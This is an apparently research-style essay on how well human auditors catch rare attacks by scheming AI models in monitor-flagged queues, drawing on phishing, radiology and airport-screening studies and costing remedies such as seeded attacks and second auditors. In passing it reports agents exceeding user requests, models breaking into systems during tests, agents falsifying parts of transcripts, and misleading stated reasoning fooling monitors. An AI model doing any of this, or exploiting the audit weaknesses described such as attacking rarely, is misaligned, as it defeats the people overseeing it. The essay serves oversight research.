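In the running example, the queue prevalence of 0.8% is an assumption, and the miss rates come mostly from studies of people looking at pictures. In 2026, several companies published figures from real queues of flagged AI activity, which suggest that 0.8% is, if anything, too high for attacks by a scheming model. It is much less certain whether the miss rates apply to people auditing AI outputs. Experiments on rare phishing emails have had conflicting results, and nobody seems to have varied how rare attacks are in the code or agent logs that people audit.

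### How rare real problems are in real queues

Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data software, reviewed 610 sessions in which its detector had flagged activity by AI agents inside the company as dangerous. Reviewers confirmed 21 of them, labelled two more as candidates, and marked 26 as needing more context. They found the other 561 to be authorised engineering or security work. Confirmed cases made up 3.4% of the flagged sessions, and the share would be 8% if every unresolved case were also confirmed.

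The share of attacks in the sense used here must be lower. Snowflake designed the detector to catch people who misuse an agent, not agents that scheme. In some confirmed cases, an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, but Snowflake does not report that any agent meant harm. It also warns that the figures do not show how accurate the detector would be in regular use, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

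Any such count depends on how many bad sessions the reviewers catch. If Snowflake's reviewers had missed 30% of them, the actual number would have been 30 rather than the 21 they found, and the true prevalence would have been 4.9%. They also left more cases unresolved than they confirmed. A psychologist who hides a tool in a picture knows it is there, but the reviewers of an agent's session may never find out whether the agent did anything wrong.

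Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding-agent sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by the company's own tests. Real use produced no alerts at the highest severity. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to read them all. If people had read 1,000 genuine alerts and found no scheming, they could be 95% confident that fewer than three alerts in 1,000 involved it. But because of the tests, fewer than 1,000 of the alerts were genuine, and auditors who overlooked every case of scheming would have reported the same result. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in real traffic.

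Anthropic ran a much larger search after its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged (Anthropic, 2026). The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Fewer than one flagged transcript in a million was a serious case. A person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 800 working years to read them all. Anthropic found no sign that the models in the seven runs had aims beyond their assigned task, so even these were not cases of scheming.

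According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second filter removes false alarms from the company's routine monitoring and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for its researchers to read. That is about 2,600 a year. If 0.8% of these sessions were attacks, as in the running example, the researchers would see about 21 attacks a year. If one in 12,500 were an attack, they would see one about every five years.

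How rare the targets are depends on what the auditor is looking for. An auditor who has to report any misconduct may find it in several of every 100 items, about the range that Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis covers best. Deliberate sabotage is far rarer, and an auditor who looks for both at once may overlook the sabotage, as the phone-game players overlooked the rarest items.

Attacks can also come in clusters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in for the AI evaluation organisation METR, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents joined the same attack within days. Average prevalence describes such a queue poorly, because auditors might read only harmless items for a year and then meet hundreds of attacks in a week. Large clusters are easier to catch. Even an auditor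 who recognises only 27% of attacks has a 99% chance of noticing at least one after reading 15 transcripts from a cluster, if the misses are independent. The worst case for human audits is a single attack after a long quiet period.

### Harder cases after a stricter filter

Filtering leaves auditors with fewer items, but those items are harder to judge. The harmless outputs that a strict filter passes on to auditors are the ones that look a lot like attacks. Most of the sessions that Snowflake's detector flagged were legitimate work that resembled something dangerous, such as security reviews, permission checks and attempts to repair a faulty system. Reviewers could clear them only by finding out who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to request it.

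In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can correct errors made by face recognition software. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports that they show the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are pairs of strangers who look very much alike.

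The study used four commercial programs and 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one program's results on a seven-point scale, from certainly different to certainly the same. Three pairs showed the same person. The other nine were false matches, three from each of three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, the threshold would accept between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and at the strictest, between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

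Volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest level and 21% at the strictest, and their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The results show that misses more than doubled while detection fell from about 91% to 79%, not by more than half as the paper's discussion says. The decline also varied between programs that were about equally accurate on their own, so a developer can't tell from a filter's accuracy how hard it will be for people to check its output.

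Rarity did not cause this result, because three quarters of the pairs were false matches at every level. In real use, a stricter threshold would make false matches both rarer and harder to recognise, and the two effects might add together.

The stricter setting would still be safer overall. Among a million pairs of strangers, the loosest threshold lets through about 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these volunteers would miss nearly 90. A threshold of one in 100,000 lets through ten, of which they would miss two. The benefit is smaller in AI monitoring, because a stricter monitor also lets some attacks pass unread.

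The loss of sensitivity also takes a different form there. Suppose an auditor with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1 recognises 69% of attacks and raises about six false alarms per 1,000 harmless items. A stricter monitor then removes the harmless items that are easiest to clear, and d′ falls by as much as in the face study, to 2.43. If the attacks look as suspicious as before and the auditor demands the same evidence, hits stay at 69% but false alarms rise to about 27 per 1,000. If the auditor becomes stricter to bring false alarms back to six, hits fall to 47%. Filtering could therefore raise the miss rate even in a queue where attacks had become more common.

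### Rare attacks in emails

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other private information, are the closest well-studied equivalent to attacks in AI outputs. In both cases, most of the text the reader has to judge is harmless, and an intelligent opponent wrote the rest.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, as in the phone game. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants knew the study was about phishing but not how many of the emails were malicious.

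Sawyer and Hancock's email study is the best direct evidence that the low-prevalence effect applies to text, but at 1% prevalence each person saw only three attacks in 300 emails. Sawyer and Hancock also point out that the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain, which they call a prevalence paradox.

*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three experiments in which people sorted emails as legitimate or not. In the second, people became less sensitive to phishing when it was rare, which is worse for auditors than a higher criterion. This differs from the meta-analysis, which found no reliable change in sensitivity.

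People detected phishing at close to chance level in all three of Sarno and Neider's experiments, and they were overconfident. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, with a d′ of about 0.5, were not much better at detecting sabotage. When people can barely tell the two kinds of item apart, rarity can't make their detection much worse, and making attacks more common would not make them good auditors.

A third study, Wei's (2023) master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the earlier findings with real emails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each group saw, and the groups did not differ significantly in misses, criterion or sensitivity. Rarity may still make a difference, since a person who sees very few phishing emails gives only a rough idea of their own miss rate. But the study with the most realistic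 emails did not find the effect, so it is not yet established for text.

### Road hazards and perimeter alarms

The effect is more consistent in visual tasks that are quite different from looking for a tool in a suitcase. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers third-of-a-second dashcam clips and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. The hazards included pedestrians, animals and cars that braked suddenly, so the drivers could not search for one familiar shape. In most of the experiments, they learned after each clip whether they had been right.

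| Experiment | Prevalences compared | Misses at the higher prevalence | Misses at the lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| The same, with a chance to correct each answer | 50% and 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback only after a miss | 50% and 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| No feedback after individual clips | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback after every clip, rarer hazards | 10% and 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

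The difference in the fourth row could easily be due to chance, which agrees with the earlier evidence that feedback drives much of the effect. In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as hazards became rarer, and the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. Sensitivity did not fall significantly in any of the five experiments, so these drivers had become more reluctant to report hazards without becoming worse at seeing them.

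In the last experiment, half of the 32 drivers read a warning that people often miss rare events and that it was important to look for them. The warning had no significant effect. But each driver saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so a single miss changed that driver's miss rate by 20 percentage points, and a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

The road study suggests that rarity matters when targets are varied and the scene is moving. It is less informative about auditors because, unlike the study's participants, they don't have to decide after a third of a second.

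Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, studied a task structured more like an audit queue. They work at Sandia, an American national laboratory concerned with nuclear security, where guards watch video of a fence each time a sensor raises an alarm. Nearly all these alarms come from weather, birds or other animals. Like an AI auditor, the guard looks only at what an automatic system has flagged.

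The Sandia researchers began with the usual search for a T among Ls, showing each person 1,000 displays over about two hours. Targets appeared in 500, 100 or ten of the displays, or only in the last one. The researchers then applied the same proportions to simulated videos of intruders at a fence. Participants grew more inclined to answer "no threat" as threats became rarer, much as expected. But only 12 people took part, none of them recruited as security professionals, and the intruders were too easy to spot. The researchers concluded that realistic experiments are useful but hard to build, and that pilot tests are essential before taking up professionals' time.

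### Code and security alerts

Studies of people who check code or security alerts use more relevant material, but their targets have been much more common than attacks in an audit queue. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had people judge simulated alerts about break-ins to a computer network. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 86% were. Even in the second group, then, 14% of the alerts were true, a prevalence many times higher than in the running example.

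The analysts studied in this line of research seem to have erred on the side of suspicion. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, link analysts' readiness to accept false alarms as real to their profession's custom of putting the detection of every intrusion ahead of avoiding wasted work. They also suggest that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms because these teach them what normal activity looks like. If this is right, harmless items are also useful to an auditor, and a team with the same custom might resist the pull towards reporting less. Axelsson, by contrast, expected that an officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

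Code reviewers detect some kinds of flaw much more often than others. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) asked developers to review code changes containing planted security flaws. Of those who received an easily recognised flaw, 81% found it, compared with 40% of those who received a less recognisable flaw that was just as simple to repair. Many of the developers who missed the security flaw said they had been looking for other defects or had already found some. An auditor who finds an agent's careless mistake may likewise consider the item dealt with and miss sabotage in the same item.

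*Less is More* (2022), an experiment with 150 reviewers, found that those told to look for security problems were significantly more likely to find both of the planted flaws. AI auditors presumably receive such an instruction, which gives them an advantage over ordinary code reviewers. The instruction specifies what to look for, whereas people in the road study were warned only that they were likely to miss it. Neither experiment on code varied how often flaws appeared, so we can't tell whether the instruction would still help after auditors had reviewed hundreds of harmless items.

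In recent tests with text, Lijo varied how common errors were but used an AI model as the reviewer. Shenoy and colleagues used human reviewers and realistic records of AI research, but kept the share of sabotaged items at half.

### What is different for people who audit AI

Auditors have much more time per item than people in search experiments, which should protect them from hasty answers, but the items are also much longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Nobody reads such a record in full, so the auditor has to choose where to look and when to stop. Under the two-threshold account, rarity should impair both decisions.

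An auditor can search a log for a file name, run the code or ask an AI model for a summary, while a laboratory volunteer can only look. These tools may matter more than the auditor's psychology. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, Wijk and colleagues had over 1,000 extremely long transcripts to examine and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on the forum version of the report expects employees who handle alerts to generally see several layers of AI summaries instead of the logs themselves.

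If auditors read summaries, they can recognise evidence of an attack only when the summary preserves it. If summaries preserve the evidence in 80% of attacks and auditors recognise 93% of what they are shown, the hit rate is 74%, even if rarity has no effect on the auditors. A good summary could also raise the hit rate by bringing together suspicious steps that lie thousands of lines apart. We can't determine from experiments in which people examine the original picture whether summaries are more likely to lower the hit rate or raise it.

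Expertise probably affects sensitivity more than it affects the response to rarity. The radiologists in the hospital study were experts and still missed more cancers in ordinary work than in the test session. Unlike radiologists, though, auditors work with material that keeps changing. A tumour looks the same from one year to the next, but an auditor may have to judge a new model's work in a codebase that other models have largely written. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what programmers say about their work, describes a vicious circle in which large volumes of AI code lead to shallower reviews, which leave people with less understanding of the code they have to review next. Other programmers said that reviewing AI code had made them better at spotting subtle bugs. These opinions suggest, without measurements to confirm them, that an auditor's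 d′ may change over months in either direction.

Auditors also receive much less feedback than most volunteers in these experiments, which may spare them part of the effect.

The greatest difference is that the target may be trying to pass for something harmless. Tumours don't try to deceive radiologists, although smugglers do hide weapons from baggage screeners. An agent's log also usually contains the agent's explanation of its actions. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed one of the four incidents because the model's stated reasoning misled them. A human auditor might be misled in the same way, particularly if every earlier explanation of that kind had turned out to be true. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so an auditor can't always assume that the record itself is accurate.

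Sawyer and Hancock consider the possibility of attackers deliberately keeping attacks rare so that defenders become worse at noticing them. A scheming model could benefit from this effect without knowing about it, because attacking rarely is already a sensible way to avoid discovery. In radiology and driving, by contrast, the number of tumours or hazards doesn't depend on how closely anyone is looking. Studies of those fields may therefore understate the problem for auditors, but longer reading times and better tools could just as well make the problem smaller for them.

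### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same kind of agent logs to three groups of auditors, with attacks making up 50% of the logs for one group, 5% for another and 0.5% for the third. Shenoy and colleagues' test resembles the first group's condition. The other two groups would show how similar auditors perform on similar logs when attacks are rare.

If everyone read 200 logs, the three groups would see 100, ten and one attacks per person. The comparison should use only one critical attack per auditor, placed towards the end, after the auditor has had a chance to get used to how common attacks are. Each critical attack would go to one auditor in each group, so that no group had easier ones. Speed and colleagues similarly put a target in every participant's last display.

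The number of auditors needed depends on how large a decline the experiment has to detect. If the hit rate falls from 93% to 70%, as it did for Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers, about 44 auditors per group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At ten minutes a log, 200 logs take each auditor a little over four working days, and the three groups together need 4,400 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $264,000, which is less than the roughly $400,000 worth of AI use in Wijk and colleagues' investigation. Detecting a decline from 93% to 85% would cost much more because it would take about 240 auditors per group.

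The harmless logs would have to be ones that a monitor had actually flagged, since randomly chosen logs would be too easy to clear. The attacks would have to be harder to spot than Sandia's intruders, which were obvious, and easier than Sarno and Neider's phishing emails, which were close to undetectable. Only a pilot test can establish whether the attacks fall in that range. The researchers should also settle their predictions and analysis methods between the pilot and the main study, as Lijo did after a pilot of 66 trials.

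Auditors would rate their suspicion on a scale, as the volunteers in the face study did, instead of answering yes or no. The ratings would show how hits and false alarms change together across the range of possible thresholds, so the researchers could check whether attacks vary more than harmless logs, the complication that makes a steady d′ hard to interpret in baggage screening. The 44 auditors in the rarest condition would judge 8,756 harmless logs between them, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would produce about 53 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate.

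The four views of human audits predict different results. If rarity only raises auditors' criterion for reporting an attack, hits and false alarms should both fall while sensitivity stays the same. If auditors stop reading too soon, sensitivity should also fall, and records of which parts of each log they opened should show that many never reached the incriminating lines. If they decide that reading isn't worth the effort, the time they spend on each log should drop, and paying them more for each confirmed attack should raise it again. Those who think a small budget is enough could accept any of these results as long as the hit rate stayed reasonably high.

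Such an experiment would not include attacks chosen by a scheming model, which might differ from those that people write or instruct a model to produce. It also could not test prevalences much below 0.5%. At 0.05%, each auditor would have to read 2,000 logs to see one attack, which would take about two months. Developers would still have to extrapolate from the three groups to queues as clean as the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. In those queues, auditors would catch a much smaller share of attacks if the hit rate falls with the logarithm of prevalence than if it levels out.

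## Whether seeded attacks, feedback and second auditors restore detection

A developer that suspects its auditors are missing rare attacks can try remedies that psychologists have tested on other kinds of search, though most of these have failed. The best-known attempt, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), tested seven changes to the task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only one of them helped people find more of the rare targets.

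### Bursts of common targets

Some of the measures that failed are ones a manager might try first. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that making people spend longer on each image did not reduce misses when the search was difficult. Giving the same images to two people helped little, because when one missed a target the other tended to miss it too. Adding a common target of a different kind, a water bottle in 44% of the images, did not help people notice a gun that appeared in 1% of them.

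Interrupting the search with bursts of common targets worked. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, because bombs are too hard for untrained people to spot, as Wolfe explained in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. They practised on 300 images, half of which contained a weapon, then searched 1,000 images without feedback, only 2% of which contained one. Ten times during this search, they got a burst of 40 images, half with weapons, and received feedback on their answers. With these bursts, they missed no larger share of the rare weapons than of common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, because they had gone back to the criterion that people use when targets are common.

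Half of the images in the bursts contained a target, so the feedback was not mostly corrections of false alarms. Feedback that mostly corrects false alarms can make people more reluctant to report anything.

Two later studies tried bursts on professionals, one on cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and the other on the newly trained airport screeners tested by Wolfe and colleagues. Chen and Howe report that in both studies the criterion fell during the burst and stayed lower in the ordinary images that followed, and that sensitivity also rose. The benefit wears off over a few dozen images, so an auditor who reads 48 items a day might need a burst every day.

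Researchers have since tried other remedies that also failed. Some used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not looked at, but this did not make their searches more thorough. Others filmed people at work, which improved detection in general but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets.

The most striking success after 2007 was reported in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, which had people pick out the object most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the effect of rarity. But a screener who followed this rule would pick something out of every bag, so somebody would still have to decide which choices were weapons. When other researchers added that decision as a second step, the effect came back. An auditor could likewise mark the most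 suspicious passage in every item, which might prevent misses from careless reading, but would still have to judge whether the passage was an attack.

### Seeded targets mixed into ordinary work

Seeded targets can appear one at a time during normal work instead of in bursts, so nobody has to stop for a practice session. The first of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements. In it, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, without feedback. About half of the students also got a block of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. The others got 50 extra displays scattered through the session, all with a T. After each extra display, a red circle showed where the T was.

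Compared with a session without extras, both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts. False alarms stayed at about 2% or below. The students also took longer to answer that there was no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

The second experiment tested whether seeding one kind of target helps people find another. 160 students looked for two letters, a T among Ls and an O among Qs, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. For some students, all 50 seeded targets were the same letter. For others, the seeded targets were split 80/20 or 50/50 between the two letters. Detection of a letter improved more when it made up a larger share of the seeded targets, and did not improve when it was never seeded.

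Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 students, using the 80 to 20 split and larger displays. Seeding raised the overall hit rate from 68% to 76% and led the students to look in better places. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 18% to 12.5%, and for about the first 12 glances they favoured objects that resembled the more frequently seeded letter. They became no better at recognising targets they had looked at, so there was no sign of a shift in criterion. They also did not examine more objects before giving up, which is evidence against a higher quitting threshold, although slower "no" answers in the other experiments suggest that a higher threshold may play some part.

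The fourth experiment removed the feedback for some of its 81 students, who then had no way to tell seeded targets from real ones. Seeding still helped. Across both groups, the hit rate for the frequently seeded letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the change for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making a target seem more common. Students who received feedback did better overall, 75% against 68%, but the difference between the groups was not reliably larger in the sessions with seeded targets, so feedback may have had little to do with it. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a seeded target that someone overlooks can't make targets seem more common unless feedback points it out.

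Becker and colleagues attributed the improvement to better searching, whereas the 2007 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people demanded less evidence and raised more false alarms. The difference may be due to the targets. A T is hard to mistake for anything else once a person looks straight at it, but a gun in a cluttered suitcase is easier to confuse with something harmless. The students searching for Ts raised so few false alarms that Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′ or the criterion.

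Seeded attacks might teach auditors where to look in a long log. But if seeding also made auditors more willing to call an apparent mistake sabotage, false alarms would be more likely.

### Twenty years of seeding at airports

Airports already seed targets on a large scale. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes three messages that the screener may see: one for finding the weapon, one for missing it, and one for raising an alarm when the software had inserted nothing, which tells the screener to treat the alarm as real.

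Many countries require the system. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of the inserted weapons must take extra training and pass a test before they go back to work. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging, so the improvement may come partly from greater interest in the job.

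Seeded weapons are useful only if they look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the weapon in a bag. In some unrealistic images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse.

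Screeners at this airport found 88% of the inserted weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the screeners would find a smaller share of real weapons, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. A screener may also learn to look for signs of the software instead of weapons.

Imitation attacks in AI monitoring could have the same faults. If a developer adds a malicious line to ordinary code, the line may stand out because its style differs or nothing else in the log leads up to it. Auditors would then practise recognising the developer's insertions. The airport results suggest building the imitation into a complicated item, which has more plausible places for it.

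### Seeding compared with a second reader

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between seeding and other uses of its auditors' time. Chen and Howe compared two such uses for breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed having only one person read each image at first and using the time saved for seeded images, or *catch trials*, with feedback. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told their volunteers about the seeding because radiologists would have to know about it too.

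In the first experiment, the targets were faint Ts on a noisy background. In the second, they were blurred discs resembling malignant tumours, mixed with sharp-edged discs representing benign ones. Seeding probably raised the hit rate in both experiments, with odds of about nine to one in each. But in the second experiment the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided not to recommend one.

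The comparison was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, and slightly uneven. In the seeded version, an image marked by the first reader counted as positive if either of two reviewers agreed, whereas the double-reading version used only one reviewer. The extra chance of confirmation may have produced some of the additional false alarms as well as some of the hits. The workload also differed in the first experiment, where people in the seeded version took 23 seconds to clear an image instead of 14. Still, seeding was compared with adding a second reader and roughly matched it, so the experiments do not show that seeding is worse than doing nothing.

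### What a second or third auditor adds

If an auditor recognises 70% of attacks and a second auditor reads the same items independently, the chance that at least one of them recognises a given attack is

1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 91%

The false alarms add up in the same way. If each auditor wrongly reports 0.6% of the harmless items, the two together report about 1.2%, or 12 per 1,000 instead of six. Lowering the criterion would produce many more. An auditor with a d′ of 3 who moved from a 69% hit rate to 91% by demanding less evidence would raise about 49 false alarms per 1,000.

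In practice, two readers miss many of the same cancers. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found that a second radiologist raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%, whereas it would have reached 87% if the two readers' misses had been independent. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a rise from 87.8% to 94.8%, compared with 98.5% under independence. Second readings of 28,636 women's mammograms found 11 more cancers, or about one for every 2,600 extra readings.

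The second radiologist thus supplied about a fifth of the possible gain in one programme and about two thirds in the other. If auditors overlapped to a similar degree, a second auditor would raise a 70% hit rate to between 74% and 84%. Radiologists also discussed their disagreements before deciding, so one reader could talk the other out of a correct suspicion, as happened with one cancer in the first study.

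Laboratory results are mixed too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* counts the 2007 paper among those in which double reading helped, but Chen and Howe cite it as evidence against double reading. A later laboratory experiment with mammograms found a clear benefit. Whether a second look helps depends on why the first one failed. Some misses recur, as Li and colleagues found with faint letters, and *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) attributes these to the target itself. A second auditor should therefore help most with attacks that the first missed through a lapse of attention, and least with attacks that look innocent to everyone.

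A developer who worries about false alarms might have three auditors vote. If each has a chance p of recognising an attack, independently of the others, a majority recognises it when all three do or when exactly two do:

majority's hit rate = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Three auditors who each have a 70% hit rate and decide by majority vote recognise 78.4% of attacks, while two such auditors recognise 91% if either can raise the alarm. Majority voting improves detection only when each auditor's hit rate is above 50%. At 49%, the majority of three recognises 48.5%. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage test had a hit rate of 51%, which a majority vote among three would raise by half a percentage point.

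Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that rarity can lead people to miss more than half of the cases they are looking for. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When 25% were cancerous, the majority missed fewer than individuals did, as one would normally expect. The students knew how common cancerous cells were in each block, so they had all become reluctant to call a cell cancerous for the same reason, and adding voters could not correct for that.

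### Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how confident an auditor is, so an auditor who thinks there is a 40% chance that an item is an attack votes the same way as one who is sure it is harmless. Epping and colleagues tested an alternative in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Some users answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give a probability. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The other two thirds represented the real work, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. Among the images with feedback, the share that were cancerous was also 20% for half of the groups, but 50% for the other half.

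Balanced feedback reduced misses on the real work, which had not changed. It also increased false alarms, so the two errors became about equally common. With the realistic 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones.

Epping and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. Their formula turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

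ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

The images with known answers determine α and β. Raising β shifts every answer towards suspicion, and raising α spreads the answers further apart. With invented values of α = 2 and β = 2.3, a stated probability of 36% becomes 76%, while 10% becomes only 11%.

In the groups with 20% feedback, correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60%. But when Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's corrected answers and then corrected the average, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The averages had been too low but still informative. Roughly three quarters of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% were cancerous, and a simple cut-off at 50% would have cleared all the images in that range.

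This is the best combination of few misses and few false alarms in any of these studies, and the method achieved it without balanced feedback. However, it needed nine people per image and a stock of images with known answers. Looking at a cell also takes much less time than reading an agent's log, and 20% prevalence is far higher than an auditor would see. The method would suit a short list better than a whole audit queue. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer cut the queue to 56 items, 6.4 of which were attacks on average. Nine auditors could each read all 56 in a combined total of about ten and a half working days. If they did as well as the app's users, they would catch 5.8 of the attacks, compared with about four for a single auditor who missed 35% to 40%.

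### Rewards, false feedback and the choice of auditors

Higher rewards for finding rare targets have had mixed results. They helped somewhat in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. That paper also cites an earlier experiment in which higher rewards restored detection, and two others that contradict this finding.

Rewards may work better combined with seeding, as Yin and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, the bounty had to be about $1,350 per confirmed attack. If seeding raises the share of attacks to 10%, a bounty of about $108 is enough. The developer pays about the same in total, because it pays the smaller bounty more often. But an auditor who doubts that the model is scheming now has a reason to read, since the seeded attacks are certainly there.

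Employers could also mislead auditors about their performance. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback*, 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour. The researchers told people in one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer tumours than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not change. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, in the hope of reducing both, misses did not fall and false alarms rose. Auditors who found out that their employer had made up their error rates would have good reason to ignore its later feedback.

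Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the effect of rarity in a search for letters but not in mammograms, perhaps because people already cared about finding cancer. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses in mammograms. A similar warning to drivers in the road-hazard study had no significant effect, so an employer can't expect much from such appeals.

Selecting auditors for their ability to find rare targets may be more promising. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a set of short tests and a search task in which 10% of displays contained a target. Visual working memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion and performance on the same search with common targets together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets. The best single predictor was the search with common targets, which took only 54 displays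 after practice. An equivalent test for auditors, with 54 items at ten minutes each, would take nine hours per candidate. It would probably overstate how many rare attacks the candidates would find, but it could still show which candidates would find the most.

### What the remedies would cost

The table applies the main remedies to the running example, in which one auditor takes 21 working days to read a queue of 1,008 items, eight of them attacks. At the start, the auditor recognises 70% of the attacks and raises about six false alarms. The row for bursts uses the 2007 ratio of 40 extra items to every 100 ordinary ones and the assumption that the extra items restore a criterion of 0. The row for scattered seeds uses enough seeds to raise prevalence to 10%, the level at which Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 16% of tools.

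| Remedy | Extra reading | Attacks caught, of 8 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.6 | about 6 |
| Bursts of common seeded attacks | 8 days | 7.4 | about 67 |
| 103 scattered seeded attacks | 2 days | 6.7 | 6 to 22 |
| Second auditor, either can report | 21 days | 5.9 to 6.7 (7.3 if independent) | up to 12 |
| Majority of three auditors | 42 days | 6.3 if independent | almost none |
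| Nine auditors, corrected average | 168 days | 7.3 | about 30 |

Scattered seeds could produce a range of false alarms, depending on why the seeds work. If they lead auditors to search in better places, as Becker and colleagues found, false alarms need not rise. If they only lead auditors to lower their criterion for flagging an attack, a d′ of 3 implies about 22 false alarms.

Which remedy takes the least work depends on how long a false alarm takes to investigate. If it takes a day, the 61 additional false alarms from the bursts take far more time than the eight days of extra reading, and a second auditor is less work. If it takes an hour, the bursts take about 16 days of work in all and catch more attacks than the second auditor would.

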